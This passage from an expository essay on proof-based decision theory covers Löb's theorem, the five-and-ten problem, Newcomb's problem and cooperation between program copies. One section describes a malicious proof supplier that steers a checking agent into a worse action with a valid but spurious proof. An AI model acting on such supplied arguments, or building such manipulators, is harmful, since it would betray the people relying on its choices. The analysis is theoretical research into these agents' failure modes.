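Causal reasoning assigns the opponent some fixed probability p of cooperating. Cooperation then brings 2p on average and defection brings 3p+(1−p), or 2p+1, so defection is better by 1 for every p. The proof-based agent can very easily prove that A()=A2(), because the two definitions are the same text. That leaves two promises, "A()=C implies U()=2" and "A()=D implies U()=1", and the agent cooperates because 2 is more than 1, regardless of how much the opponent gets. Soares and Fallenstein get the same answer from their own algorithm, which finds no proof that either action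 brings 3 and then finds a proof that cooperating brings 2.

Many decision theorists hold that defecting against a perfect copy is rational. Soares and Fallenstein disagree, but in their longer report they accept the causal view in one case. They say a programmer who can change the agent after someone has copied it, but before it acts, should make it defect.

The same concession applies to U2(). If A2() is already in place and returns 1, a programmer who can rewrite only A() does best with a program that returns 2, which gets 1,001,000. But the lemma is false for the rewritten program. The promises are a guide for an agent whose copy still matches it, and they don't apply to a programmer who changes one copy and leaves the other the same.

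### Recognising a copy by proof

An agent could also look for copies of itself by comparing source code. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses the name CliqueBot for a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. CliqueBot can't be exploited, but two CliqueBots will defect against each other even if they differ only in how they encode formulas as numbers. A programmer could give the program a list of acceptable opponents, but would have to decide in advance which ones to include.

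Another approach is to draw a graph of the environment in which one node stands for the agent's algorithm and arrows lead to everything the algorithm determines. Soares and Fallenstein object that this requires first finding every place the algorithm occurs. They ask how one would recognise the algorithm in an opponent whose code is deliberately obscure or in a different programming language.

They argue that proof search makes this step unnecessary. Given a description of the environment and of the agent's algorithm, a proof of what happens if A()=a "will implicitly identify the agent", however the environment contains it, so the search needs no list of the agent's locations. This is right, but recognizing the agent is now part of finding the proof. If A2() is A() translated into machine code and run on a simulated computer, the lemma requires a proof that the translation and the simulator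 are correct, at least for this program. That proof could be far longer than the four lines above.

Slepnev's *AI cooperation in practice* (2010) has a striking case in which two quite different programs can prove that they agree. Programs A and B each know both source codes. Each searches for a proof that A and B return the same value, returns 1 (cooperate) if it finds one, and otherwise returns 0. Leaving aside the limits on proof length, the argument runs as follows:

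1. If S proves A()=B(), both programs find the proof and return 1, so A()=B().
2. S can follow step 1 from the two source codes, so S proves "if A()=B() is provable, then A()=B()".
3. By Löb's theorem, S proves A()=B(), and both programs cooperate.

The programs can have different length limits and even different proof systems. Slepnev's later draft, *Loebian cooperation version 2*, describes programs of this kind that cooperate regardless of differences in coding style or comments. Nesov valued the 2010 result because it showed that an agent can prove the promises it needs in this game.

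In more recent work, an agent runs its opponent's program instead of reasoning about it. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, regard this as more practical than proof search. An agent that uses simulation also responds in the same way to any two opponents that behave identically. But Barasz and colleagues point out that if two programs each simply simulate the other, neither ever finishes.

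In Remark 3.1, Benson-Tilsen also gives recognising copies as the reason for using promises about A() itself instead of evaluating each policy by putting it in the agent's place. In U2(), replacing A() with the policy "return 2" while leaving A2() unchanged gives a utility of box2+1,000, whereas the policy "return 1" gives box2, so this comparison favours taking both boxes. The lemma is about A() and doesn't carry over to a program that replaces it.

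### Where recognition fails

No procedure can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they return the same output. Take any program M, and let A2() run M first, discard the result and then do whatever A() does. If A() halts, A2() agrees with it exactly when M halts. A general test for agreement would therefore solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible. For two programs without inputs that both halt, running them settles the question, but the agent can't use that proof. The problem can be worse for agents that are formulas of arithmetic, like those Barasz and colleagues study. They note that it is easy to write two such agents for which neither PA nor any of an infinite series of stronger systems can prove what the first does against the second.

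The agent and the predictor can also return the same action even when the agent can't use that fact. Suppose A2() in Newcomb's problem is the one-line program "return 2". The agent quickly proves that box2 is empty, and therefore that action 1 brings 0 and action 2 brings 1,000. It returns 2, so the two programs agree. But "A()=A2()" has no short proof, because such a proof would also give a short proof of "A()=2", which Sawin's argument rules out.

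Near-copies cause a different problem. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an opponent that does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. A search for perfect copies would miss this opponent, even though its correlation with the agent still affects the agent's payoff. With their payoffs, cooperation brings 0.8×2=1.6 on average and defection 0.8×1+0.2×3=1.4. The two are equal when the opponent matches the agent 75% of the time. If the world program computes these averages itself, the agent can prove a definite utility for each action, but whoever writes the program has to know the 80% figure and include it.

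Contributors to the LessWrong discussion *What program are you* disagreed about whether an agent must first determine which computation it is. One asked whether a player should see itself as controlling both players when they run the same program on different data. Another replied by comparing the agent to a pocket calculator that shows 6 after someone types 3+3. An observer can read the result as a fact about the sum, about the circuit, or about 3+3 being even, and if the reasoning is sound, all three readings lead to compatible conclusions about other calculators. A reasoner that overlooks a program similar to itself will do worse but won't contradict itself.

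That answer leaves the hard part to a general theory of reasoning about mathematics under uncertainty, which the participants agreed they didn't have. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) says that functional decision theory, a later theory in the same line, still needs an account of when two algorithms are similar.

The Prisoner's Dilemma argument also depends on the payoffs being symmetric. A reader of Nesov's post suggested giving the two players slightly different payoffs and passing each call a number identifying the player. Someone objected in reply that it isn't natural to model different players with the same agent program.

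Suppose each player's program contains that player's own payoffs, and mutual cooperation brings the second player 2.1 instead of 2. Both players still prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, but their programs are no longer the same text, so the one-line proof of the lemma no longer works. If mutual cooperation brings the second player only 0.5, the programs cannot both find a proof of the lemma in a sound system. If they did, the first would compare 2 with 1 and cooperate, the second would compare 0.5 with 1 and defect, and the system would have proved that their outputs are equal when they differ.

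## The five-and-ten problem and proofs that mislead

An agent that can recognise its own copy in a predictor may still fail at a much easier task. Suppose the agent can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and only the money matters. With action 1 for the five and action 2 for the ten, the world program is:

```
def U():
    if A() == 1:
        return 5
    return 10
```

The agent needs two promises, "A()=1 implies U()=5" and "A()=2 implies U()=10". Both follow from this code in a few lines, and an agent that acts on them takes the ten. The five-and-ten problem is that some agents with full access to their own source code take the five instead, because they have a valid proof of "A()=2 implies U()=0".

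The bad promise is a statement about the agent, though it looks like a plain falsehood about the world. If A()=2, the utility is 10, so the promise is false. If A()≠2, the promise is true because its "if" part is false. Both steps can be proved in S, and the agent returns either 1 or 2, so S proves that the bad promise holds exactly when A()=1. A proof that the ten is worthless is therefore, in effect, a proof that the agent takes the five.

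### True promises, wrong action

The module in the comment under *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, which asserts only true promises and still steers the agent wrong, is easy to fit to this world. Let it assert one utility for each action, and let the agent take the action with the larger one:

| Asserted for action 1 | Asserted for action 2 | Action taken | Payoff | Both promises true? |
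|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 2 | 10 | yes |
| 0 | 10 | 2 | 10 | yes |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | yes |
| 5 | 7 | 2 | 10 | no, action 2 paid 10 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 | no, action 1 paid 5 |

A truthful module has to be right about the action the agent takes, but it can output any claim about the other action as long as the agent still rejects that action. The commenter had once hoped to rank such modules by how much probability they gave to false sentences. By that measure, the modules in the top three rows are all perfect, though one of them costs the agent $5. Someone replied that a module can be "100% truthful and evil at the same time". According to another comment in the thread, nobody could prove that such a module works without assuming it is much better behaved than human mathematical intuition.

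To see the mistake, someone has to replace the agent with a different program, such as one that always returns 2, and find that it gets 10. Checking the module's promises against what happened won't reveal the mistake. *Embedded Agency* points out that whoever set up the problem can easily make this replacement, because they have already separated the agent from the rest of the world. The agent itself can't observe how the world would treat a different agent.

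Accepting only promises that come with proofs doesn't necessarily exclude the bad promise. In this world, proving the bad promise amounts to proving "A()=1", that the agent takes the five. A bounded search can't reach the proof that traces the agent's run, but Löb's theorem can supply a proof that doesn't require tracing it.

### An agent that falls back on the ten

The simplest agent with this fault, also from *Embedded Agency*, takes the ten unless it can prove that the five is better:

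```
def A():
    search for a long time for proofs in S of
        "A()=1 implies U()=x, and A()=2 implies U()=y",
        where x and y are 0, 5 or 10
    if the search found a proof with x > y:
        return 1
    return 2
```

This looks like a cautious design, but if the search is long enough, the agent always takes the five. Let P be the sentence "A()=1 implies U()=5, and A()=2 implies U()=0". S can reason as follows:

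| Line | Sentence | What it uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The search finds a proof of P | assumption |
| 2 | A()=1 | line 1, the code of A(), 5>0 |
| 3 | U()=5 | line 2, the code of U() |
| 4 | A()≠2 | line 2 |
| 5 | P | lines 3 and 4 |
| 6 | If the search finds a proof of P, then P | lines 1 to 5, dropping the assumption |

Line 6 has the form that Löb's theorem requires, so S proves P. The search finds the proof, and the agent returns 1. Since the search has a limit, "provable" must mean provable within that limit, so the argument needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. That version works if the limit is large enough.

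The search also finds the ordinary proof, with x=5 and y=10, but it makes no difference because this agent responds only to proofs that favour the five. The 2010 algorithm would have listed both promises about action 2 and acted on the one with the higher utility, 10. If the programmer makes the five the fallback and has the agent return 2 when y is larger than x, the ordinary proof is enough for the agent to take the ten.

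More thinking time doesn't help the agent whose fallback is to take the ten, because a longer search makes it more likely to find the spurious proof. Experience doesn't correct the mistake either, because the agent never takes the ten and so never sees what utility it would get from it.

### When the agent knows its search order

Benson-Tilsen derives the same bad choice for the oracle agent described earlier, which has no fallback. For each action, this agent tries utilities in a fixed order and keeps the first provable one. It then takes the action with the largest kept utility, breaking ties in favor of the higher-numbered action.

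Suppose the agent tries 5 first for action 1 and 0 first for action 2. S then proves every line of this table:

| Line | Sentence | What it uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A()=1 implies U()=5 | the code of U() |
| 2 | S proves "A()=1 implies U()=5" | line 1 |
| 3 | A() keeps 5 for action 1 | line 2, **the search order** |
| 4 | If S proves "A()=1", then S proves "A()≠2" | A() has only one output |
| 5 | If S proves "A()=1", then S proves "A()=2 implies U()=0" | line 4, an implication with a false "if" part |
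| 6 | If S proves "A()=1", then A() keeps 0 for action 2 | line 5, **the search order** |
| 7 | If S proves "A()=1", then A()=1 | lines 3 and 6, the code of A(), 5>0 |
| 8 | A()=1 | line 7, Löb's theorem |

If S is sound, line 8 is true and the agent takes the five.

Benson-Tilsen marks the steps shown here as lines 3 and 6. Each goes from "a proof exists" to "the agent acts on that proof", which doesn't follow for most agents, because an agent might find another promise about the same action first and keep that one. The steps work here because the oracle finds every proof that exists and S can prove which utility the agent asks about first. For that, S needs the source code of A(), including the search order. Benson-Tilsen concludes that this particular kind of self-knowledge is dangerous.

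The same argument can't also show that A()=2, since S would then contradict itself. It fails because, unlike the argument for the five, it requires S to show that a proof is missing. Suppose S proves "A()=2". The agent still keeps 5 for action 1, because it tries 5 first and gets a yes. To conclude that the agent returns 2, S has to show that the agent keeps 10 for action 2, and therefore that the oracle says no to 0. The oracle says no only if S has no proof of "A()≠2". But S can't rule out such a proof, even assuming that it proves "A()=2", because doing so would mean proving its own consistency.

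### Predicting the choice from the first guesses

The first utility the agent tries for each action and the action's true utility are enough to predict what an agent of this kind will do in any simple world. Benson-Tilsen assumes that S is sound and that S proves the true promise for every action.

Under these assumptions, the agent always keeps either the first utility it tried for an action or the true one. If S proved a promise with any utility other than the true one, it would prove every promise about that action, as in the argument for Newcomb's problem, so the agent would have stopped at the first utility it tried.

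Say that one action's number *beats* another's if it is larger, or if the two are equal and it belongs to the higher-numbered action. This builds in the agent's rule for ties. Benson-Tilsen's definitions are then:

- An action is *above* another if its true utility beats the other's true utility. Otherwise it is *below*.
- An action *dominates* another if its true utility and its first-tried utility both beat the other's first-tried utility.
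- An action is *safe* if it dominates every action above it and no action below it dominates it.

Benson-Tilsen proves that exactly one action is safe and that the agent takes it. With a longer list of actions, a single pass finds the safe one by comparing each new action only with the winner so far.

With the two bills, action 2 is above action 1, since 10 beats 5. The agent therefore takes the five if action 1 dominates action 2, and otherwise takes the ten. Here are three search orders:

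| First tried for actions 1 and 2 | Does action 1 dominate action 2? | Kept for actions 1 and 2 | Action | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 0 | yes: its true 5 and its first-tried 5 both beat 0 | 5, 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 0, 0 | no: its first-tried 0 only ties with 0, and action 2 wins ties | 0, 10 | 2 | 10 |
| 10, 10 | no: its true 5 does not beat 10 | 10, 10 | 2 | 10 |

Domination matters because of Löb's theorem. Suppose action 1 dominates and S proves "A()≠2". The agent then keeps the first utility it tries for action 2. For action 1 it keeps either the first utility it tries or the true one, and either one beats the utility kept for action 2. So if S proves that the agent doesn't take action 2, the agent doesn't take it. S can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem S proves "A()≠2".

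In the 0, 0 case, Löb's theorem leads the agent to the better action. Suppose S proves "A()≠1". The agent then keeps 0 for action 1 and either 0 or 10 for action 2. Action 2 wins either way, by the tie rule if both values are 0. By Löb's theorem, S therefore does prove "A()≠1", and the agent keeps the spurious promise "A()=1 implies U()=0". It still takes the ten, because the promise only makes the five look worse. If ties went to action 1, action 1 would win instead, and the agent would get 5 with the same search order.

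*Embedded Agency* similarly describes a person who knows they will take the $10 and thinks that to take the $5 they would "have to be blind". This absurd prediction is harmless because it makes the worse option look bad. An equally absurd prediction that makes the better option look bad can lead the formal agent to choose the worse one.

The agent that starts with 10 for both actions also keeps a spurious promise. Its first check for action 2 succeeds, so it keeps 10. Since no utility in this world is larger and action 2 wins ties, S proves "A()=2". S therefore also proves "A()=1 implies U()=10", so the agent keeps 10 for action 1 as well, and only the tie rule decides between the two actions. If the agent started with a number that no action yields, such as 11, it would keep the correct values, 5 for action 1 and 10 for action 2. Benson-Tilsen compares starting from the top in this way to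 a rule of Nesov's, under which the agent immediately takes any action it can prove it will not take.

So in all three cases S proves which action the agent takes, and the agent keeps one spurious promise. This doesn't conflict with Sawin's argument about short proofs of the agent's own action, because that argument applies to an agent that collects every promise it can prove. Benson-Tilsen's agent stops checking promises about an action once it finds one that is provable.

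If the first utility the agent tries for each action can be 0, 5 or 10, there are nine possible pairs, written here with the five's utility first. The agent takes the five for two of them, (5, 0) and (10, 0). In both, the utility it first tries for the ten is lower than the one it first tries for the five and lower than 5, the actual utility of taking the five.

### A valid proof from someone else

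An agent can also take the five when nothing is wrong with its own proof search, if someone else supplies the proof. Slepnev, who posts on LessWrong as cousin_it, worked out an example after Fallenstein warned that spurious proofs might be a problem and other readers asked for a formal version. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, cousin_it (2012) gives the agent a proof P as input. If P is a valid proof that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Otherwise, it works out what to do itself.

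The post formalizes "action a is best" as "the utility is u if the agent takes a, and at most u if it doesn't". In a first attempt, the world might call A(P) and the agent might look for a proof of "A(P)=a implies U()=u, and A(P)≠a implies U()≤u".

This can't work, because P would have to be a proof whose last line is a sentence about A(P), and that sentence contains the whole text of P. P would then contain a full copy of itself plus other symbols, which is impossible for a finite text.

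Slepnev's solution is to replace the text of the proof with a program, Q, that produces it. The name "Q()" stands for whatever the program returns. Even with the program's code written out in full, it can be much shorter than the proof:

```
def A(P):
    if P checks out as a proof in S, for some a and u, of
        "A(Q())=a implies U()=u, and A(Q())≠a implies U()≤u":
        return a
    return an action found by other means

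def U():
    return 5 if A(Q()) == 1 else 10
```

A sentence about A(Q()) can now be the last line of the proof that Q() returns. A quine relies on the same trick.

Let X be the sentence "A(Q())=1 implies U()=5, and A(Q())≠1 implies U()≤5". X means that the five is the best the agent can do. Q goes through the proofs in S one by one until it finds a proof of X, and returns that proof. The definitions of X and Q refer to each other, so each has to rebuild the other's text by quining.

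It isn't obvious that Q ever stops. If X has no proof, Q searches forever and the agent never receives an input. But S can reason about what would happen if X did have one:

| Line | Sentence | What it uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S proves X | assumption |
| 2 | Q() returns a valid proof of X | line 1, the code of Q |
| 3 | A(Q())=1 | line 2, the code of A |
| 4 | U()=5 | line 3, the code of U() |
| 5 | A(Q())=1 implies U()=5 | line 4 |
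| 6 | A(Q())≠1 implies U()≤5 | line 3, which makes the "if" part false |
| 7 | X | lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | If S proves X, then X | lines 1 to 7, dropping the assumption |

By Löb's theorem, S proves X, so Q finds a proof and stops. The agent checks the proof, finds no error, returns 1 and gets 5.

S proved a true statement, even though the ten was available and X rules out getting more than 5 from any other action. The first part of X holds because the agent returns 1 and the utility is 5. The second part holds because it only concerns what happens if the agent returns something else, which it doesn't. If the agent had returned 2, X would have been false, but then S would not have proved it.

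The table doesn't include the action the agent would have found by other means. Even if that action were taking the ten, a valid proof would still divert the agent to the five. The same argument works for an action that pays less than 5. If a third action paid 0, Q could search for a proof that the third action is best, and the agent would take it. Slepnev concluded that valid mathematical arguments can make such an agent choose any action.

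So even an agent that checks every line of a supplied proof has to trust the supplier's choice of which valid proof to send.

Nesov commented on the post that Q is dangerous because it accepts only the spurious argument and because the agent acts on whatever Q finds. A natural argument also follows from the code of U(): "A(Q())=2 implies U()=10, and A(Q())≠2 implies U()≤10". An ordinary search would accept either proof. Nesov called Q's rejection of the natural one "motivated skepticism" and drew a half-joking lesson about "Oracle AI", that if an agent takes what the oracle says seriously, the oracle "can argue you into doing anything at all".

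Q is malicious by design, but Slepnev warned that a programmer could also build a bad searcher by accident, for example by favouring actions that are likely to have shorter proofs.

### Could the world do the misleading?

In the comments on the post by cousin_it (Vladimir Slepnev), a reader called orthonormal asked whether Q was needed. Suppose the agent goes through proofs in order of length and acts on the first one that names a best action. Orthonormal asked whether someone could then write a world program that makes a particular spurious proof come first, and Slepnev didn't know.

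Another reader, gRR, made several attempts. In an early one, the world program also searches for a proof that action 1 is best, in the form "A()=1 implies U()=5, and A()≠1 implies U()≤5". Slepnev replied that Löb's theorem doesn't obviously apply, because the agent might first find a proof of something else and act on that. gRR tried to rule this out by arguing that any other proof would make the formal system unsound. But the agent can't assume its system is sound, for the same reason it can't assume the system is consistent.

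A later version avoids this difficulty but changes the problem. If its search finds the proof, utility is 5 for action 1 and 0 for any other action. This makes the sentence true whenever it has a proof within the limit, whatever the agent does, so the theorem applies. This holds for every agent, so with a long enough search, utility is never 10 and action 1 is actually best. gRR noticed this and called it a wrong solution to the original problem.

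These attempts failed at the step Benson-Tilsen points out, between a proof existing and the agent acting on it. The forum post *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* uses this to object to the five-and-ten argument itself. The argument works if an agent ignores every proof except that of one particular sentence, but such an agent can only take the five or run forever, and it isn't trying to maximise utility.

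That description fits Q well, but it doesn't fit the agents in the examples. The agent that reads Q's proof would accept a valid proof in favour of either action. The agent with the ten as its fallback acts on any proof that the five is better, and Benson-Tilsen's agent treats both actions alike except in the order of its questions. The objection does count against looser versions of the argument, which assume, without giving a reason, that an agent will act on the spurious proof before it finds an ordinary one.

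### The step that needs the agent's code

The search-order derivation and the supplied proof both depend on a step about how the agent responds to proofs. Benson-Tilsen's derivation uses "if S proves 'A()=1', then A()=1", and Slepnev's goes from "Q() returns a valid proof of X" to "A(Q())=1". Neither step follows from the code of U(). To prove them, S needs premises stating that the agent searches for or checks proofs and what it does with the ones it accepts. Once S proves that a proof of some statement would make that statement true, Löb's theorem implies that S proves the statement itself.

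The ordinary proofs of "A()=1 implies U()=5" and "A()=2 implies U()=10" contain no such line and would be valid for any program in the agent's place. One reader of Slepnev's post therefore proposed that the agent check a supplied proof without having its own source code.

Fallenstein's *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* instead examines the agent's rule for choosing an action. The note, written around a MIRI workshop in December 2013, compares Slepnev's agents with a design by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff. Their agent takes an action only if it has proved that the action achieves a fixed goal. It needs to prove only one implication, and taking the action makes the "if" part true. If S is sound, the agent then achieves the goal. The agent doesn't rely on any promise about an action it rejects, so a vacuous promise can't mislead it.

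With the goal "U() is at least 7", this agent can take the ten but never the five. It avoids the five-and-ten problem because it only looks for an action that is good enough. If the bills were worth $8 and $10, both would meet the goal, and the agent might take the $8.

Real agents can seldom find the best action, let alone prove that it is best. Fallenstein shows that the problem also arises for agents with a more modest aim, which the note calls "meliorizers". A meliorizer has a fallback action and departs from it only after proving that another action yields more utility. To do that, it has to prove a promise about the fallback action, which it then doesn't take. The agent above that falls back on the ten is an example.

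### Adding uncertainty

An agent that uses probabilities runs into trouble if it is certain of its own action. To judge the ten, it needs the probability of each payoff given that A()=2. If it is certain that A()=1, that probability is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. A common suggestion is that no real agent could be certain of its own action, because even an agent that knows its source code perfectly can't be sure that its hardware will run the code correctly.

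A small chance of error gives every action a nonzero probability, so the agent can calculate the expected utility of each one, but the results can still be misleading. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. The damage would make it insane, and much else would probably go wrong too. The agent therefore predicts that going right would be terrible, and keeps going left. The prediction may be accurate for damaged agents, but it is weak evidence about the right path itself. Uncertainty about the world doesn't remove the difficulty either. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still go wrong in the usual way when it reasons about that case.

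Dmytry, a reader, proposed giving the agent a small random chance of changing its mind, which would rule out proofs that it never takes the ten. Slepnev answered with Newcomb's problem, where the world runs the agent's program twice, once to forecast its choice and once to make it. If both runs use the same random number, whoever wrote the world program has in effect told the agent where its copies are. If the runs use separate numbers, the agent learns nothing about the forecast from a random change in its choice. To connect the two, it again has to reason about what its program returns.

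## Checking promises with the agent's code hidden

The misleading proofs in the five-and-ten problem all need axioms about how the agent responds to proofs. In March 2012 Dmytry, commenting on the post by cousin_it (Slepnev), proposed removing those axioms. Under this proposal, whoever gives the agent a proof does not also provide the agent's source code. The agent treats its output as an opaque variable, works out what utility the world returns for each value, and outputs the value with the highest utility.

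Dmytry thought this would also handle Newcomb's problem, as long as the problem states as a fact that the prediction is perfectly accurate. An agent that knows only a variable doesn't distinguish money put in the box before the choice from money put in afterwards.

Slepnev doubted that such an agent could check promises, because it has to recognise sentences of the form "A()=a implies U()=u, and A()≠a implies U()≤u", which seemed to him to require the source code of A(). He asked whether Dmytry meant sentences that mention only U, and what those would look like.

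Dmytry answered that the problem statement already contains the symbol. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor predicts "you", and "you" means A(). Nobody states the problem by describing a brain simulation neuron by neuron and leaving readers to notice that the brain is theirs. If a world did contain the agent's full code, the agent could obtain its own code with a quine, find that code in the world and replace it with the symbol.

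### A name without a definition

Slepnev's objection is right if the sentence has to include the agent's code. In the bare language of arithmetic, "A()=1" is a long formula describing a run of A(), which nobody can write without the code. But a formal language can also have a short name for the agent's output. Nesov had already set up promises this way in *Notion of Preference in Ambient Control* (2010), which adds one constant symbol for the actual action and another for the actual outcome. Promises then don't need to quote either program. The agent recognises the possible actions as strings of text, so it doesn't need to understand what the symbol stands for.

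Nesov's action symbol still has a definition. Let w(x) be the arithmetical formula for "A() returns x". Even Robinson arithmetic, which is roughly PA without induction, proves w(n) for the number n that the agent returns and refutes w(m) for every other number m. Nesov defines the symbol A by adding the axiom w(A). If the agent returns 1, the enlarged theory proves A=1.

Dmytry's proposal keeps the symbol c but deletes the axiom that defines it. W(x) is the world program with x in place of every call that names the agent. A promise is a sentence of the form "c=a implies W(c)=u".

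### The theorem on constants

A standard theorem of logic determines which of these promises S can prove. The Open Logic Project's *Derivability and the Quantifiers* states that if any set of axioms proves φ(c), and the constant symbol c occurs neither in the axioms nor in the formula φ(x), then the axioms also prove "for every x, φ(x)".

This holds because no axiom states a special fact about c that the proof of φ(c) could use. Replacing c with an unused variable on every line therefore leaves a correct proof, now about an arbitrary number. *The rule of generalization in FOL, and pseudo-theorems*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, cites Paul Cohen's book on set theory for the same result. Some of PA's induction axioms may mention c, but the argument still works because replacing c with a variable in an induction axiom gives another induction axiom.

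Now suppose that S proves a promise about c:

| Line | S proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | c=a implies W(c)=u | assumption |
| 2 | For every x, x=a implies W(x)=u | line 1, theorem on constants |
| 3 | a=a implies W(a)=u | line 2, with a for x |
| 4 | W(a)=u | line 3, because a=a |

Conversely, suppose S proves W(a)=u. If c=a, substituting c for a gives W(c)=u, so S proves "c=a implies W(c)=u". Together, the two directions show that S proves this implication exactly when it proves W(a)=u.

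The checker may also need an axiom that c is 1 or 2, which mentions c. The result still holds, because S without that axiom proves "if c is 1 or 2, then c=a implies W(c)=u". The theorem applies to this longer sentence, and its first condition is true when x is one of the two actions.

### One utility for each action

It follows that a consistent S proves at most one utility for each action. If it proved both "c=a implies W(c)=u" and "c=a implies W(c)=v" for different u and v, it would prove that W(a) equals both numbers. When the agent's code is visible, two such proofs show only that A()≠a, which may well be true. S never proves c≠a for a possible action a, because by the theorem it would then prove a≠a.

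If W(a) halts, S can trace the run and prove its value. If S is consistent, it can't also prove a different value, so the one utility it can prove is correct. S doesn't need to be sound. The 2010 algorithm had to finish its search because a later promise might override a bad one. A code-blind agent can stop as soon as it has one promise for each action, so it doesn't need a limit on proof length as long as W(a) halts for every action.

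In the five-and-ten problem, W(1)=5 and W(2)=10. A proof in S of "c=2 implies W(c)=0" would yield a proof that W(2)=0, which contradicts W(2)=10, so no such proof exists if S is consistent. The Löb derivation for the agent that takes the ten by default fails at its second line, which infers "A()=1" from "the search finds a proof of P". That inference relied on the code of A(), and no axiom connects the search with c.

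The malicious proof searcher also fails. To show that the five is best, it now has to find a proof of "c=1 implies W(c)=5, and c≠1 implies W(c)≤5". By the theorem, such a proof would show that W(2) is at most 5, which is false. So the searcher runs forever, and the agent waits for an input that never comes. A hostile supplier can still withhold proofs, but the action in any proof of this form that it sends is best by the values of W.

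The code-blind checker also gets Newcomb's problem right when the world program calls the agent by name in both places. The two derivations for that world don't use the definition of A(), so they also work with c. They give 1,000,000 for action 1 and 1,000 for action 2, and Dmytry's claim holds for this program.

But W(a) is the world program with the constant a in place of each visible call. The theorem therefore shows that the code-blind check always agrees with the method of constants that Drahflow and others suggested. No proof can establish a promise about c that differs from what a run with constants would return.

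Proofs still have some advantages over runs. A proof can be short even when the run is long, and someone else can supply it. Nesov's 2010 post also allows arbitrary axioms to define an outcome, with no program to run. A checker can verify proofs about such an outcome, and the theorem on constants applies to those proofs too.

### The checker and the separate predictor

Dmytry wrote that nobody had presented Newcomb's problem with the self-reference left implicit. Nesov had done so in 2010, in the *Controlling Constant Programs* example where a separate program A2() makes the forecast and U2() calls A() only in its return line. Neither Dmytry nor Slepnev tried the code-blind checker on that world. The result of doing so can be derived in a few lines from the theorem on constants, but it is not a published result.

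Let W2(x) be U2() with x in place of its one visible call. The checker has the code of A2(), because A2() is part of the world program, but it has no axiom about c. Its promises depend on what A2() returns:

| A2() returns | W2(1) | W2(2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| 2 | 0 | 1,000 |

Action 2 is better by 1,000 in both rows, so an agent that can prove either row takes both boxes. Since A2() returns the same output as the agent, it returns 2, the opaque box is empty, and the agent gets 1,000. An agent that uses its source code to prove A()=A2() gets 1,000,000.

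The checker's proofs are correct. W2(1)=0 is the right value for a world where the visible call returns 1 and A2() still returns 2, but that combination never occurs if A2() matches the agent. Hiding the code removes the spurious proofs and brings back the dominance argument.

Nesov's definition of a *utility function* makes the difference precise. It is a function F for which the agent can prove both that F(A) equals the actual utility and what F(a) equals for each possible action a. W2 satisfies both conditions for the code-blind checker once the checker has proved what A2() returns.

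An agent that can prove A()=A2() has a different utility function, with the values 1,000,000 and 1,000. Nesov shows that if an agent had two utility functions that disagreed about an action, it could derive a contradiction from taking that action. W2 doesn't qualify as a utility function for this agent, because proving the value of A2() would also prove the agent's own choice, and the agent has no proof of that short enough to find. So the agent with source code avoids this contradiction because it doesn't know the value of A2(), which a checker that can't see the code may know.

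### When the predictor's output has no short proof

The checker may be unable to prove what A2() returns. If A2() runs the same long search as the agent, a proof that traces its run is too long for the search to find. S then proves that each action has two possible utilities, but it proves no promise, so an agent that accepts only definite utilities finds nothing and returns its default action. The agent gets 1,000,000 if the default is 1, because A2() also returns 1, and 1,000 if the default is 2. The payoff therefore depends on a default that the programmer may have chosen without considering Newcomb's problem.

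An agent that accepts comparisons does not need the value of A2(), because a proof of a few lines shows that W2(2)=W2(1)+1,000 in both cases. *Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs* allows such arguments, in which the agent proves that one action's utility is larger without proving what either utility is. The post's causal agent, which is "opaque to itself", also takes both boxes.

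Löb's theorem can also supply a proof where tracing is too long. Suppose the agent searches for a proof of "c=1 implies W2(c)=x, and c=2 implies W2(c)=y", returns 2 if it finds one with y larger than x, and otherwise returns 1. Let A2() have the same code. Let P be the sentence with x=0 and y=1,000. S can then reason:

| Line | Sentence | What it uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The search finds a proof of P | assumption |
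| 2 | A2()=2 | line 1, the code of A2(), 1,000>0 |
| 3 | W2(1)=0 and W2(2)=1,000 | line 2, the code of U2() |
| 4 | P | line 3 |
| 5 | If the search finds a proof of P, then P | lines 1 to 4, dropping the assumption |

If the search is long enough, S proves P, the search finds the proof, and the agent takes both boxes even though its default was to take only the opaque box. The derivation closely follows the one for the agent that falls back on the ten. The axioms don't define c, but they contain the code of A2(), which specifies the same responses to proofs. So hiding the agent's code from the checker doesn't prevent this use of Löb's theorem when the world contains a readable copy of that code.

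### Adding the predictor's accuracy as an axiom

Dmytry's claim about Newcomb's problem assumed that the accuracy of the prediction is part of the problem. For U2(), this means adding the axiom c=A2(). S then proves the same promises that the source-code agent would find, a utility of 1,000,000 for action 1 and 1,000 for action 2.

With this axiom, though, the theorem on constants no longer protects the checker. The axiom equates c with A2(), whose code S has, so the agent's code is in effect no longer hidden. If A2() returns 1, S can prove c=1 by tracing the run, and from that prove every promise about action 2. The trace may be too long to matter, but the code of A2() also allows shorter proofs by Löb's theorem.

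Hiding the code of A2() as well solves this. Let d be a second undefined symbol, for the output of A2(), and add the axiom c=d. Write W2(x, y) for the world program with choice x and forecast y. By the same argument as before, S proves "c=a implies W2(c, d)=u" exactly when it proves W2(a, a)=u. Each action again has at most one provable utility, and the utilities are 1,000,000 and 1,000.

This applies the method of constants to both calls. It works because somebody has already identified A2() as a program that has to vary with the agent. Dmytry's quine was meant to let the agent identify such programs itself.

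### Finding the code and replacing it

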